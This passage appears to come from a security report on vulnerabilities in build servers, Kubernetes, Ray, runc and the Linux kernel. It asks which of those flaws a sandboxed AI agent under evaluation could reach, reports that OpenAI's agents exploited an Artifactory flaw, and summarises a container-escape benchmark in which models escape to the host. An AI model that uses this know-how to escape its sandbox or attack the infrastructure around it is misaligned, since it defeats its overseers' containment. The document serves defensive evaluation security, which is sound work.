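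Harbor, another open-source registry, shows how one mistake can also be counted several times. Mirantis sells a registry built on Harbor, and its *Security Information* lists one flaw in a software library that affected nine of Harbor's container images. The library could crash when reading crafted Debian package data. A scanner that checks each image separately might report nine problems, although there is only one mistake and Harbor's developers did not make it.

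Counting the published flaws in a product's libraries can greatly overstate how many affect the product. JFrog's list of library flaws that do not affect Artifactory is much longer than its list of those that do. Often a flaw has no effect because Artifactory never uses the faulty part of the library.

### What the counts measure

A software flaw is published only if someone finds it and the maker announces it. If a product contains N flaws and a search finds each with probability p, the expected number of finds is N × p. Twenty finds could mean that the product had 40 flaws and the searchers found half of them, or that it had 2,000 and they found 1%.

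JFrog credits 12 of the 20 flaws in Artifactory's older record to two small groups. It credits seven to two people at the tyre maker Michelin, and published all seven in 2022. It credits the other five to Matthias Kaiser of Apple, two of them jointly with a colleague. If neither group had examined Artifactory, its record would have listed far fewer flaws, but the software would have been less secure.

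JFrog published no advisories in 2025, but seven of the nine flaws fixed on 27 July were almost certainly present that year, because JFrog's tables list every version before 7.111.18 as affected, with no lower limit. A flaw in Nexus lasted even longer. Sonatype's *Important security update for Nexus Repository users* describes a login credential written into the code of an internal database, which Sonatype scored 9.2 out of 10. stack.watch lists versions 3.0.0 to 3.70.5 as affected, though only if an administrator had changed a default setting.

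Capable AI models probably contributed a lot to the jump in 2026, but the records do not show how much. OpenAI's models are credited with finding eight of the flaws, and its agents also exploited CVE-2026-66384. JFrog's 2026 advisories name no finders, so the origin of most of the others is unknown. Published flaws in Nexus had also started to rise before July, with ten in the first half of 2026 compared with two in all of 2025. Publicity and human researchers could explain part of the rise in both products.

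Even so, it is more likely that people and models searched harder and found mistakes that had been there for years than that both products suddenly became much worse. Distribution's shorter list of published flaws is weak evidence of its safety unless someone has searched it as thoroughly. A smaller program that reads fewer formats may well contain fewer mistakes, but the reason for thinking so is its design, not the number of flaws published.

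A second independent search would tell us more about how many flaws remain than a longer list of known ones. If two teams examined the same version and found mostly the same flaws, few easy ones would probably be left, whereas little overlap would mean there were many more to find. CVE records usually don't show this overlap, because each flaw appears once however many people discover it.

### Whether a long list of fixes means safer software

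JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) concludes from the summer's events that defenders who can find unknown flaws will be able to remove them before attackers exploit them, if vendors respond immediately. On this view, a product with 43 recent fixes may be safer than a rival that nobody has examined.

A fully updated Artifactory server is safer than it was in June against the flaws that JFrog fixed, because attackers can no longer use them there. JFrog's customers also benefit because the company publishes its mistakes. If it repaired them silently, its list of published flaws would be shorter, but users would have less reason to update.

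How much safer the product has become depends on how many flaws remain. If searchers were running out of flaws to find, the published batches should shrink. Sonatype's have not, with Nexus counts of 11, 5, 4 and 7 from August to November, followed by the 11 advisories in December. JFrog's batches shrank in late August, to four and then one, but its October release fixed several more serious flaws.

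Updates can also introduce flaws. Sonatype's December 2025 flaw came from an update that had accidentally removed a protection, and a researcher found it through the company's bug bounty programme. Three of the 43 Artifactory flaws affected only the newest branch, 7.161, including the cache-poisoning flaw that required no account. Customers who installed 7.161.15 in July to get the nine fixes therefore also got a flaw rated high, which JFrog fixed on 12 August. Customers who got the same nine fixes on the older 7.146 branch avoided it.

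## Published flaws in CI systems, orchestration tools and container runtimes

A compromised package repository endangers the software that agents install and the network isolation around them. Other tools would give an attacker different kinds of access. A CI system stores credentials for source code, cloud accounts and publishing, and it runs code that people submit. An orchestration tool can start a program on any machine in its cluster. A container runtime starts containers and, together with the kernel, is responsible for isolating the agents inside from the host machine.

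Agents also have much more direct access to some of these tools than to others. Every program in an ordinary container makes requests to the host's kernel, but a sandbox may have no network route to a CI server.

### Build servers

In January 2024, the developers of Jenkins fixed a flaw in its command-line interface (CVE-2024-23897). The library that interpreted commands had a feature for loading files, which Jenkins had left on. According to Jenkins (2024), an attacker without permissions could use this feature to read the first few lines of a file on the controller, and an attacker with the basic permission to view Jenkins could read whole files.

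Some of those files contain the keys that Jenkins uses to encrypt stored passwords and recognise returning users. An attacker with these keys might decrypt credentials for other systems or forge an administrator's login, and then run code on the controller. Jenkins' developers had previously treated file-reading flaws as a threat to confidentiality alone. After working through these attacks, they decided to rate future ones as high impact for confidentiality, integrity and availability.

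This decision greatly changes the CVSS score. A flaw that needs only network access and affects only confidentiality scores 7.5, the rounded sum of an impact value of 3.595 and an exploitability value of 3.887. With full impact, the score is 9.8, the figure The Hacker News' *Jenkins Vulnerability Ransomware Attacks* (2024) gives for this flaw.

Whether an attacker could recover the keys depended on the server's character encoding, the rule for turning bytes into text. Jenkins read the key files as text and replaced any byte that was not valid. Under UTF-8, the encoding on more than 90% of the installations that reported statistics, about half the bytes of a random key are lost. An attacker would have to guess around 16 bytes of a 32-byte key, which is infeasible. Under Windows-1252, an encoding common on Windows, only 5 of the 256 possible byte values are lost:

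Expected loss = 32 × 5/256 ≈ 0.6 bytes

The worst outcomes therefore threatened mainly Windows servers. A Jenkins controller on Linux was probably safer than the flaw's severity score suggested, although attackers could still read ordinary text files on it. After criminals used the flaw in ransomware attacks, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added it to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities in August 2024.

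Jenkins' advisory covered 12 flaws, ten of them in plugins, which are optional extensions. Two plugins had the same file-reading flaw because they used the same library. One of the two, which accepts commands from chat services, had no fix when the advisory came out. An administrator who updates only Jenkins itself can therefore leave many of these flaws unfixed.

TeamCity, a CI system from the software company JetBrains, had two critical flaws in six months that let strangers take control of a server. JetBrains fixed the first on 18 September 2023, according to its *CVE-2023-42793 Vulnerability in TeamCity* (2023). American, Polish and British agencies reported in CISA's *Russian Foreign Intelligence Service (SVR) Exploiting JetBrains TeamCity CVE Globally* that Russian intelligence had exploited this flaw "at a large scale" since September 2023.

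The second flaw, CVE-2024-27198, let anyone who could reach the server's web interface bypass the login and become an administrator. JetBrains' *Additional Critical Security Issues Affecting TeamCity On-Premises* (2024) lists every version up to 2023.11.3 as affected. JetBrains had already patched its own cloud service and found no attacks there, but customers who ran their own servers had to install the update themselves.

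JetBrains and Rapid7, the security company that found the flaws, disagree about how long the fix took. JetBrains' *Insights and Timeline* (2024) dates Rapid7's first contact to 19 February, 14 days before the announcement on 4 March. According to The Record, Rapid7 says it reported the flaws on 15 February, which would make it 18 days. On 7 March, CISA (2024) listed the login flaw as exploited.

JetBrains fixed a companion flaw, CVE-2024-27199, in the same release. According to a GCVE entry, CISA did not add it to its catalogue until 20 April 2026. An organisation that used the catalogue to decide what to repair would have had no prompt to fix the flaw for more than two years. A listing is good evidence that attackers have used a flaw, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that they have not.

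GitLab's worst flaw of the period, CVE-2023-7028, scored the maximum of 10.0. It let an attacker have the password-reset email for someone else's account sent to an unverified address. SC Media traces the mistake to May 2023, when GitLab began letting users reset a password through a second email address. GitLab released the fix on 11 January 2024 and also supplied it for older versions. The US catalogue also lists this flaw, with a deadline of 22 May 2024 for federal agencies, according to GCVE.

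None of these four flaws required an account, so whether an agent can reach the server over the network matters far more than whether it has credentials. An agent whose sandbox can contact only a package mirror cannot send anything to a Jenkins or TeamCity server, however severe the flaw. To exploit the GitLab flaw, the attacker also had to receive an email, and few evaluators give a sandboxed agent a mailbox.

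An agent that submits code for automatic testing has some influence over the CI server even without direct access to it. Jenkins' developers confirmed one follow-on attack that worked through the text of a build log, which people who propose code changes can influence. The attacker still had to obtain the server's keys first.

In GitHub Actions, an action is a ready-made step that programmers add to an automated build, often from a stranger's repository. In March 2025, attackers altered tj-actions/changed-files, a popular action that lists which files a code change touches, so that it exposed the secrets of the builds that used it. CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party GitHub Action, CVE-2025-30066* (2025) includes access keys, GitHub tokens, package-publishing tokens and private encryption keys among the exposed secrets.

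The attackers had moved the action's existing version tags to their own code, so builds that specified one of those tags received the altered version. Container image tags can be moved in the same way. Version 46.0.1 removed the malicious code, but users whose secrets had leaked also had to replace them. The danger for an evaluator is that an outsider could steal the credentials of the pipeline that builds its test images. An agent under test would not normally control a third-party action.

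### Kubernetes and its ingress controller

An ingress controller directs web traffic from outside a Kubernetes cluster to the right program inside. On 24 March 2025, the maintainers of ingress-nginx, one such controller, fixed a batch of critical flaws. Kubernetes' *Ingress-nginx CVE-2025-1974* (2025) reported that over 40% of Kubernetes administrators used ingress-nginx and warned that the flaws could make it easy to take over a cluster.

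An attacker could exploit CVE-2025-1974 without credentials, using only a connection to the network that the cluster's pods share. In an evaluation on Kubernetes, the agent's sandbox is itself a pod, and by default every pod can contact every other. An agent on such a cluster would have had the necessary access from the start, though a company might consider the network fairly safe because it is internal.

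The danger depended partly on how operators configured the cluster. A policy that stopped sandboxes from contacting the controller would have kept an agent from reaching the flaw. The controller's permissions determined how much an attacker could gain, and a standard installation let the controller read every secret in the cluster, including passwords unrelated to web traffic.

Sandboxes do not need an ingress controller, although a cluster may have one to serve researchers a log viewer or another web page. The Kubernetes project announced in November 2025 that it would retire its ingress-nginx controller and issue no security fixes after March 2026. Clusters that still run the project's version will get no fix for any flaw found since then.

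### The dispute over Ray

Ray is an open-source framework that spreads computing work, including AI training, across many machines. In its original design, anyone who could reach its job interface could run any program through it without logging in. Security researchers reported this as a vulnerability, CVE-2023-48022, in 2023. Anyscale, the company that develops Ray, denied that it was a bug.

Anyscale explained its reasons in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023). Ray is designed to run whatever code its users send. One of the five reported flaws let a malformed web request run code on the cluster, but anyone who could send that request could already have asked Ray to run the same code. In Anyscale's view, the security boundary lies outside the cluster, and users must keep untrusted machines from connecting to it.

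Anyscale also feared that people would rely on a built-in login instead of a properly isolated network. It fixed the other four reported flaws. It accepted that "reasonable minds can differ" about authentication and promised to add it later as an extra layer.

In *ShadowRay 2.0*, a report for the company Oligo Security, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) argue that in practice many Ray users never follow the advice about networks. They counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of their first investigation. The total includes some honeypots, which are decoys set up to attract attackers, and Lumelsky and Elbaz confirmed only a portion of the servers as vulnerable or compromised.

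Evidence of actual attacks is more reliable than the count of exposed servers. *ShadowRay*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of attack campaigns, records attacks on education, cryptocurrency and biopharmaceutical organisations from September 2023 to March 2024. SecurityWeek's *Ray AI Framework Vulnerability Exploited to Hack Hundreds of Clusters* reported that intruders stole information and installed cryptocurrency miners. Oligo found a new group carrying out similar attacks in November 2025.

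Anyscale is right that the malformed request gave an attacker nothing extra, but only because Ray already gave full control to everyone who could connect. This shows that the design was consistent, but not that it was a sensible default for software that thousands of people would install in a hurry.

A later flaw, CVE-2025-62593, weakens Anyscale's case for relying on the network for protection. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-62593 Detail* describes an attack through a developer's Firefox or Safari browser. A developer's computer that is properly inside the trusted network can still pass on an outsider's request. Ray's developers fixed the flaw in version 2.52.0. According to The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch after a flaw in the Ray AI*, CISA added it to the catalogue on 17 August 2026 and gave federal agencies three days to update Ray or stop using it.

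The same version introduced the promised authentication, two years after the original dispute. Ray's *Token Authentication* lists "disabled" as the default, so an administrator who installs the new version and changes nothing still has a cluster without a login. Saglam (2025), in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, instead called the authentication "opt-out", which would mean it is on unless someone disables it.

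Turning on authentication would help an evaluator stop agents in separate sandboxes from sending jobs to the cluster. It would do much less about an agent whose code runs directly inside a Ray job, because all parts of the cluster share one token. Ray's *Security* tells developers to run only trusted code and to use separate clusters for work that needs isolation, since Ray does not try to isolate one job from another. Both sides of the dispute agree on this, and the advice rules out running an agent's commands as ordinary Ray jobs.

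NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023) marks the flaw as "Disputed" and includes Anyscale's position. It classifies the flaw as server-side request forgery, although it describes an attacker running code. Lumelsky and Elbaz point out that a scanner can detect the CVE, but users can't remove it by upgrading to a particular version.

### Container runtimes

Docker and most Kubernetes clusters start containers with a program named runc. It runs as root on the host while it prepares a container, so a bug in this step can let the container's contents affect the host.

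CVE-2019-5736, disclosed in February 2019, let an attacker inside a container overwrite the host's copy of runc and gain root on the host. The attacker had to be root inside the container and either supply its image or have write access to a container in which someone later ran a command from outside. Administrators might run such commands occasionally to investigate a fault, but an evaluation harness runs them constantly to carry out an agent's tool calls. An agent with root in an unpatched Docker sandbox would therefore have met the conditions in normal use.

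In January 2024, runc's maintainers fixed CVE-2024-21626, a flaw in which runc left open a reference to the host's file system. A process in the container could then start in a directory on the host and read or change files there. An attacker could cause this with a malicious image, or by preparing a directory in which someone outside the container later started a command. Whether an agent could use the second method depended on how the harness chose the working directory.

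The three runc flaws of November 2025 (CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565 and CVE-2025-52881) concern the steps in which runc attaches files and devices to a new container. An attacker who interfered with those steps could bypass runc's protections for sensitive kernel files and escape the container. The attacker needed influence over how the container started, for example through a crafted image or build file. An agent may have that influence if its task is to build or launch containers on the same host, but not if it only works inside a container that is already running.

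For both the 2019 and 2025 flaws, runc's maintainers recommended mapping the container's root user to an unprivileged user on the host, which Docker does not do by default.

Containers that use graphics processors need another privileged component, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which connects the container to the host's hardware and drivers. In September 2024, NVIDIA fixed CVE-2024-0132, a flaw with a severity score of 9.0 that gave a crafted image access to the host's file system. The security company Wiz had reported it about four weeks earlier. The fix was incomplete, so NVIDIA issued another in February 2025 under a new number, CVE-2025-23359. In July 2025 it fixed a third flaw, CVE-2025-23266, which also scored 9.0 and could let a malicious image run code with the host's privileges.

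All three toolkit flaws depended on the image, which the evaluator normally chooses before the agent starts. An evaluator who runs a benchmark with images from an unknown publisher takes a risk that has little to do with the model. The toolkit also matters because tasks that need a GPU are often less isolated, as in METR's Hawk.

### The Linux kernel

CVE-2022-0847, a kernel flaw known as Dirty Pipe, let any user who could run a program change files they had permission only to read. By altering the right file, an ordinary user could become root and threaten every container on the machine.

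The flaw had been in the kernel since version 5.8, released in 2020. Max Kellermann, who found it, reported it on 20 February 2022, and the maintainers released corrected kernels three days later. Each Linux distribution then had to prepare its own update, and administrators had to restart their machines to use it. Administrators of a cluster running week-long evaluations may put off that restart.

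Dirty Pipe's CVSS score is only 7.8 because exploiting it requires local access, which an agent in an ordinary container already has. A kernel flaw also played a part in the OpenAI incident of July 2026.

The number of kernel CVEs is a poor guide to this danger. Since early 2024, the kernel's developers have issued the identifiers themselves, and they assign one to almost any fixed bug that might affect security. This produces thousands of entries a year, most with no demonstrated use to an attacker. An evaluator needs to know which bugs a program in a container can trigger, and the CVE list is not organized that way.

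### Which flaws an agent could reach

The table is written from the perspective of an agent that can run programs in a container but has no special permissions elsewhere. "With disclosure" means the fix was available when the maker announced the flaw.

| Flaw | Access required | Consequence | Time to fix | Does an agent normally have this access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jenkins, CVE-2024-23897 | Network route to the controller | Reading files, and sometimes running code | With disclosure | Only if the sandbox can reach the controller |
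| TeamCity, CVE-2023-42793 | Network route to the server | Control of the server | With disclosure | Only if the sandbox can reach the server |
| TeamCity, CVE-2024-27198 | Network route to the server | Administrator rights | 14 or 18 days after the report | Only if the sandbox can reach the server |
| GitLab, CVE-2023-7028 | Network route and a mailbox | Takeover of an account | With disclosure, about eight months after the flaw appeared | Rarely |
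| tj-actions, CVE-2025-30066 | Control of the action's code | Theft of build secrets | Within days of the attack | No |
| ingress-nginx, CVE-2025-1974 | Connection to the pod network | Control of the cluster | With disclosure | Yes, if the controller is present and pods can communicate freely |
| Ray, CVE-2023-48022 | Network route to the cluster | Running code on the cluster | Two years, for an optional login | Only if the agent can reach the cluster or runs inside it |
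| runc, CVE-2019-5736 | Root in a container where someone runs commands from outside | Root on the host | With disclosure | Often |
| runc, CVE-2024-21626 | Control of the image, or of the directory where a command starts | Access to the host's files | With disclosure | Sometimes |
| runc, three flaws of November 2025 | Influence over how a container starts | Escape to the host | With disclosure | Only if the agent builds or starts containers |
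| NVIDIA toolkit, CVE-2024-0132 | Control of the image | Access to the host's files | About four weeks, then five months for a complete repair | No |
| Linux kernel, CVE-2022-0847 | Ability to run a program | Root on the host | Three days after the report | Yes, in an ordinary container |

Ranking these flaws by severity score would almost reverse their order. The GitLab flaw scored 10.0 and those in Jenkins and TeamCity scored 9.8, but an agent in a sandbox with a tightly limited network cannot reach any of them. The 2019 runc flaw scored 8.6 and Dirty Pipe scored 7.8, and an agent could have met the conditions for both from inside an ordinary container. The ingress-nginx flaw is the exception, because it scored 9.8 and a default cluster gives every pod the access it required.

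Most of these flaws no longer threaten an evaluator who installs updates. The access they required is still useful to know, because the next flaw in the same component is likely to require similar access. Flaws in runc have required some control over a container's image, its configuration or the way commands start inside it.

### Unsafe settings and excessive permissions

Most of the flaws in the table are mistakes in code, which a maker can correct for every user at once. Many other weaknesses come from configuration. An administrator may run a container with full privileges, give it access to Docker's control interface, or attach cloud credentials that cover far more than the task requires. These weaknesses don't receive CVEs because the software is working as its makers intended, so there is no faulty version to replace.

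Software makers are inconsistent about whether they treat an unsafe default as a vulnerability. A Jenkins plugin for GitLab used to include, by default, projects that outsiders had shared with a group, so an outsider could get Jenkins to build code of their choosing. Jenkins' developers assigned that default a CVE and changed it. Ray was assigned a CVE for its missing login, but its maker rejects the CVE. Kubernetes lets all pods communicate by default, and its maintainers' documentation leaves that setting to administrators. An evaluator who compares the three products by their CVEs would learn more about their makers' policies than about the risk.

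Settings also determine how much damage a coding error can do. Another flaw in the January 2024 Jenkins advisory, CVE-2024-23898, let a malicious website send commands to Jenkins through a visitor's browser. If visitors without an account had no permissions and the browser did not send the user's login, the attacker could learn little beyond what the file-reading flaw revealed. If the administrator had chosen the setting "Anyone can do anything", the attacker could run code on the controller, although the flaw's severity score was the same in both cases.

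Vulnerability scanners that compare installed versions with the CVE list have the same gap. A fully updated host can pass such a scan while its containers run with full privileges. Finding this problem requires checking the configuration itself. Lumelsky and Elbaz recommend a tool that does this for Ray by testing whether outsiders can reach a cluster.

There is very little public data on how often evaluators make such mistakes. The count of exposed Ray servers is a rare attempt to measure an unsafe deployment, but it covers only machines visible from the internet. An agent starts inside the network, where it may find services that outside surveys can't count. Marchand and colleagues therefore tested whether models could escape from containers through unsafe settings as well as coding errors.

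## How quickly such flaws are exploited and repaired

Attackers can exploit a published flaw before many operators install the update. They took over a server three days after JFrog published CVE-2026-82329, an Artifactory flaw that could make a stranger an administrator. Two weeks after publication, about half of the servers in one company's scans still had the flaw.

### The first days of CVE-2026-82329

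JFrog published the flaw on 28 August 2026. It released fixes for all six supported branches of Artifactory the same day, according to Bissett's *JFrog Patched Every Supported Artifactory Branch in a Day* (2026). Fastly, which delivers and filters web traffic for other companies, counted attempts to exploit the flaw across its network.

| Date in 2026 | Attempts Fastly counted | Other events |
|---|---|---|
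| 28 August | None | JFrog publishes the flaw and its fixes |
| 29–30 August | Fewer than ten a day | |
| 31 August | About 75,000 | Attackers take over OpenInfra Europe's server |
| 1 September | About 171,000 | A working exploit becomes public |
| 2 September | About 406,000 | CISA lists the flaw as exploited |

Security companies testing for the flaw made nearly 98% of the attempts on 31 August. Real attackers made most of the attempts from the next day, and the number of addresses involved soon grew from a few to nearly 1,400. Many of the attackers' attempts probably had no effect, because they tried thousands of servers without checking which ones ran Artifactory. The counts therefore show how fast interest spread, but not how many servers attackers took over.

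One confirmed victim was OpenInfra Europe, which supports open-source software for data centres. *OpenInfra Europe's JFrog Artifactory instance breached, packages potentially compromised* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the intrusion happened on 31 August, a day before the public exploit appeared. The organisation noticed only on 15 September, after a legitimate user could not get in. It told everyone who had downloaded packages since 28 August to stop using them. An evaluator who relied on a server like this could have run tampered packages for two weeks without knowing.

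CISA gave federal agencies until 5 September to act, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers Chain JFrog Artifactory Flaws to Gain Admin Control and Plant Backdoors* (2026). Fastly warns that installing the update does not cancel access tokens an intruder has already created, so administrators of exposed servers also had to revoke tokens and look for unfamiliar accounts.

### How long servers went without a fix

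The security company Wiz checked Artifactory servers for three flaws that attackers were exploiting. Smith (2026), in *More JFrog Artifactory Bugs Are Under Attack, and All Three Have Patches*, gives the results:

| Flaw | Time since JFrog announced it | Servers that still had it |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-82329 | Two weeks | 49% |
| CVE-2026-42018 | One month | 62% |
| CVE-2026-42016 | Six weeks | 59% |

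Wiz found that between 15 August and 8 September, attackers combined the last two flaws to gain administrative control. Some created an administrator account less than five minutes after their first request. An evaluator who reviews the server's logs once a day would usually see such an attack only after it had succeeded.

Many of these servers were more than a few weeks behind. CVE-2026-42016 affects only versions before 7.133.11, so it never affected the 7.146 branch. JFrog supports each branch for 18 months, and the end date for 7.146 implies that JFrog released it in April 2026. At least 59% of the servers were therefore still on a branch older than 7.146 in September.

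JFrog also took longer to repair some branches than others. It fixed CVE-2026-42018 in the 7.146 branch on 28 April but in the 7.133 branch only on 12 August, 106 days later and three days before the first attacks that Wiz saw. Until then, installing every update for the older branch would not have protected customers from the flaw.

Users of unsupported versions got no fix. Support for the 7.104 branch ended on 30 July, 29 days before JFrog published CVE-2026-82329. Bissett points out that JFrog's advisory does not mention this branch, so users of the branch could not tell from it whether they were vulnerable. They probably were, because the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) lists all versions before 7.111.21 as affected.

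Attackers have also exploited flaws in other development tools. CISA listed the TeamCity login flaw as exploited three days after JetBrains announced it, but took about seven months to list the Jenkins file-reading flaw. An intruder exploited 700 servers running Gogs, a program for hosting source code, while no fix was available, according to the report *Zero Day*.

Old versions can also stay in circulation for years. ITPro's *A concerning number of Log4j downloads are still vulnerable four years on* cites Sonatype's finding that about 13% of downloads of Log4j, a widely used logging library, still contained a notorious flaw from 2021. Even if an evaluator updates a repository server promptly, the server can still supply old, vulnerable packages.

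### Exploitation across all software

Cornelißen's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports VulnCheck's estimate that attackers exploit about 1.4% of published flaws, a share that has stayed roughly constant.

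A constant 1.4% share of a doubled total means twice as many exploited flaws. Other counts show less growth. The Next Web reported in the summer that attackers had exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, compared with 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025. Google's researchers counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, already more than the 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*.

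These numbers depend heavily on the source. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard that combines several catalogues, recorded 674 newly listed exploited flaws over the same eight months, nearly five times Google's figure. It does not divide exploited flaws by published ones, because more organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which increases the number of published flaws even if attackers' behaviour does not change.

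Catalogues of exploited flaws are also incomplete. VulnCheck set up decoy servers running OpenEMR, a medical records program, after more than 100 flaws in it became public in November. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that attackers were exploiting five of these flaws within 24 hours of CVE numbers being assigned to them. The decoys recorded attacks on eight OpenEMR flaws, none of which was in CISA's catalogue by 4 December.

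Attackers appear to be getting faster at exploiting the flaws they choose. An adviser at the security company Recorded Future told Carrier Management (2026) that the average time to exploitation had fallen from 72 hours in 2025 to 24 hours in 2026. Google's researchers attribute the year's rise in exploitation mainly to quick attacks on flaws that already had fixes. They think attackers may be using AI to compare software versions and study patches.

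Repair is harder to measure. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found in other people's software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), in Infosecurity Magazine, reports that VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers. About 4% of these reports had led to a recorded fix.

The true share of flaws fixed is probably higher. VulnCheck credits Anthropic with 442 CVEs, about twice the number marked as fixed, and software makers usually publish a CVE when they have a fix ready. Some maintainers had also been given little time to respond. But even if the true number of fixes were several times larger, most of the reported flaws would still be open. By July, 126 CVEs had come from the ledger, and attackers had exploited only one of them, according to The Next Web.

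### Why the 1.4% does not apply to evaluations

The 1.4% reflects the choices of outside attackers, who can pick any target on the internet. They usually prefer software that many organisations use and that offers them money, information or access to other systems. They have little reason to study a flaw that needs an account on an internal server and works only under unusual settings.

An agent can attack only the software it can reach, and most of the year's 100,000 flaws are in programs that no evaluator runs. But it may examine every feature of the one repository server available to it, including features that no criminal would bother to attack. CVE-2026-66384, the medium-severity flaw that OpenAI's agents exploited, is an example of a flaw in such a feature.

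The share can also be much higher for a single product. Of the 43 Artifactory flaws that JFrog published between 27 July and 28 August, attackers or agents had exploited at least four by early September. That is 9%, more than six times VulnCheck's average. Artifactory is an extreme case because it attracted so much attention that summer, but an evaluator who uses it needs to plan for its level of risk rather than the average product's.

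This difference affects which flaws to repair first. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) recommends prioritizing repairs by exploitation data, exposure and business impact instead of severity alone. That makes sense for a company with thousands of flaws to repair, but an evaluator who waits for evidence that outsiders have exploited a flaw may leave it open to an agent that can already use it.

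The Stack notes that most organisations with mature security should already keep Artifactory off public networks. This makes an unpatched server hard for outsiders to reach, but it doesn't protect evaluators from the agents they test, which can still reach the server because they install packages from it.

### A worked example

How much faster repair would help depends on how many services the agents can reach. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a service gains four flaws a year that an agent could find and use, and that each stays open for 30 days. The average number open at any moment is:

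Average open = 4 × 30/365 = 0.33

If flaws appear at random and independently of one another, the chance that at least one is open at a given moment is:

Chance = 1 − e^(−average open) = 1 − e^(−0.33) = 28%

With ten such services, the average number open is ten times higher, at 3.3.

| Services agents can reach | Days each flaw stays open | Average number open | Chance that at least one is open |
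|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0.33 | 28% |
| 10 | 30 | 3.3 | 96% |
| 10 | 3 | 0.33 | 28% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.033 | 3% |

An evaluator with ten services must therefore repair flaws ten times as fast to be as safe as an evaluator with one. Preventing agents from reaching nine of the ten services would reduce the risk by the same amount.

Real flaws do not appear independently. JFrog fixed nine in a single release in July, and a mistake in a shared library can affect several services on the same day. If each service's four flaws arrived together about once a year, the average number open would stay the same, but the evaluator would have flaws open on fewer days, with more open at once. The chance that at least one was open would fall from 28% to 8% for one service and from 96% to 56% for ten.

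The 30-day assumption is plausible, since more than half of the servers that Wiz checked still had CVE-2026-42018 after a month. The assumption of four usable flaws a year is much less certain, because nobody knows how many flaws a capable agent could find in a given product.

### Flaws that nobody has reported

The example counts exposure from when a flaw becomes public, but an evaluator testing an agent that can find unknown flaws is exposed as soon as it installs the faulty version.

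CVE-2026-82329 had been in Artifactory for at least 13 months before JFrog announced it. JFrog's advisory lists the whole 7.117 branch as affected, and the branch's support dates imply a first release in mid-July 2025. An evaluator who installed that release, and then every update on the day it came out, would have run a vulnerable server for about 410 days. Installing the fix 30 days late would have added only 7% to that time.

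Suppose every flaw in the invented example stayed hidden for 410 days and the evaluator repaired it three days after disclosure. A single service would then have about 4.5 open flaws on average and a 99% chance of having at least one. If agents could find only a tenth of these flaws before disclosure, but could use all of them in the three days after it, the chance of at least one usable flaw would be 38%, still higher than the 28% for an evaluator who took 30 days to repair known flaws.

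Fast patching is still worthwhile because a published flaw is much easier to exploit than an unknown one. Fastly saw attempts more than double on the day the Artifactory exploit became public, even though security testers had largely stopped. But fast patching could not have protected the Gogs users, or OpenAI in July, from flaws that had no fix.

### The cost of haste

Installing updates quickly can also break things. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, separate outages affected Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA). The Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) reports that organisations were rushing to patch flaws that AI had found, and that patching can cause faults. The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to this patching.

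The other outages are weaker evidence. The government and the companies said they had no evidence of a link between the outages, and Microsoft said AI had not caused its own. The NSA case shows that hurried patching can bring down an important system, but not how often it does.

A failed update can distort an evaluation's results as well as interrupt it. If the package repository stops working, agents may fail tasks because they cannot install a library, and their scores will understate their abilities. An update can have the same effect without an outage if it blocks legitimate package sources, as JFrog's July release could. Updating halfway through a long evaluation may also make earlier and later runs hard to compare.

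An evaluator can test an update on a spare server first, but the known flaw stays open during testing. For a flaw like CVE-2026-82329, which attackers were exploiting by the third day, a week of testing would have been too long unless the evaluator paused the evaluation or cut the agents off from the server. JFrog offered a configuration change for administrators who could not upgrade quickly, which would have given evaluators some time for testing.

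## Controlled tests of agents against this software

Vulnerability records describe what an attacker with a certain kind of access could do, but not whether an AI agent could find and exploit a flaw without help. Researchers can test this by giving agents a target they can attack without harming anyone. The UK AI Security Institute has tested whether agents can escape from a container, what they can learn from inside a sandbox, and whether they can take over a company's network.

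### A benchmark for container escapes

SandboxEscapeBench is a set of 18 tasks that Marchand and colleagues from the University of Oxford and UK AISI released in March 2026. In each task, an agent has a command line inside a container and must read a secret from a file on the host. The researchers planted a known weakness in every task: four in orchestration, eight in the container runtime or its settings, and six in the kernel or in how it separates containers. The weaknesses include Dirty Pipe and the runc flaws of 2019 and 2024.

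The host is a virtual machine, so an agent that escapes the container is still confined. Inspect runs outside the virtual machine and passes the agent's commands into the container, much as it does in an ordinary evaluation.

The instructions tell the agent that it is in a container, that it should escape, and that it may do whatever this requires. They do not tell it which weakness to look for. The agent runs as root in most tasks and can connect to the host and the internet, but it has no search tool, and nobody monitors it or tries to stop it.

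Each model had five runs per task, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens (fragments of text that the model reads or writes) per run. A security expert rated the difficulty of the tasks from 1 to 5. The escape counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

| Level | Tasks | Typical weakness | Time a professional would need | Escapes by Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Full privileges, or access to Docker's control interface | Under 10 minutes | 15 of 15 runs |
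| 2 | 3 | Excessive permissions in the container or cluster | 10 to 30 minutes | 15 of 15 |
| 3 | 7 | Known flaws in runc and the kernel, or unusual privileges | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 14 of 35 |
| 4 | 2 | Known flaws in Kubernetes | 30 minutes to 1 hour | 0 of 10 |
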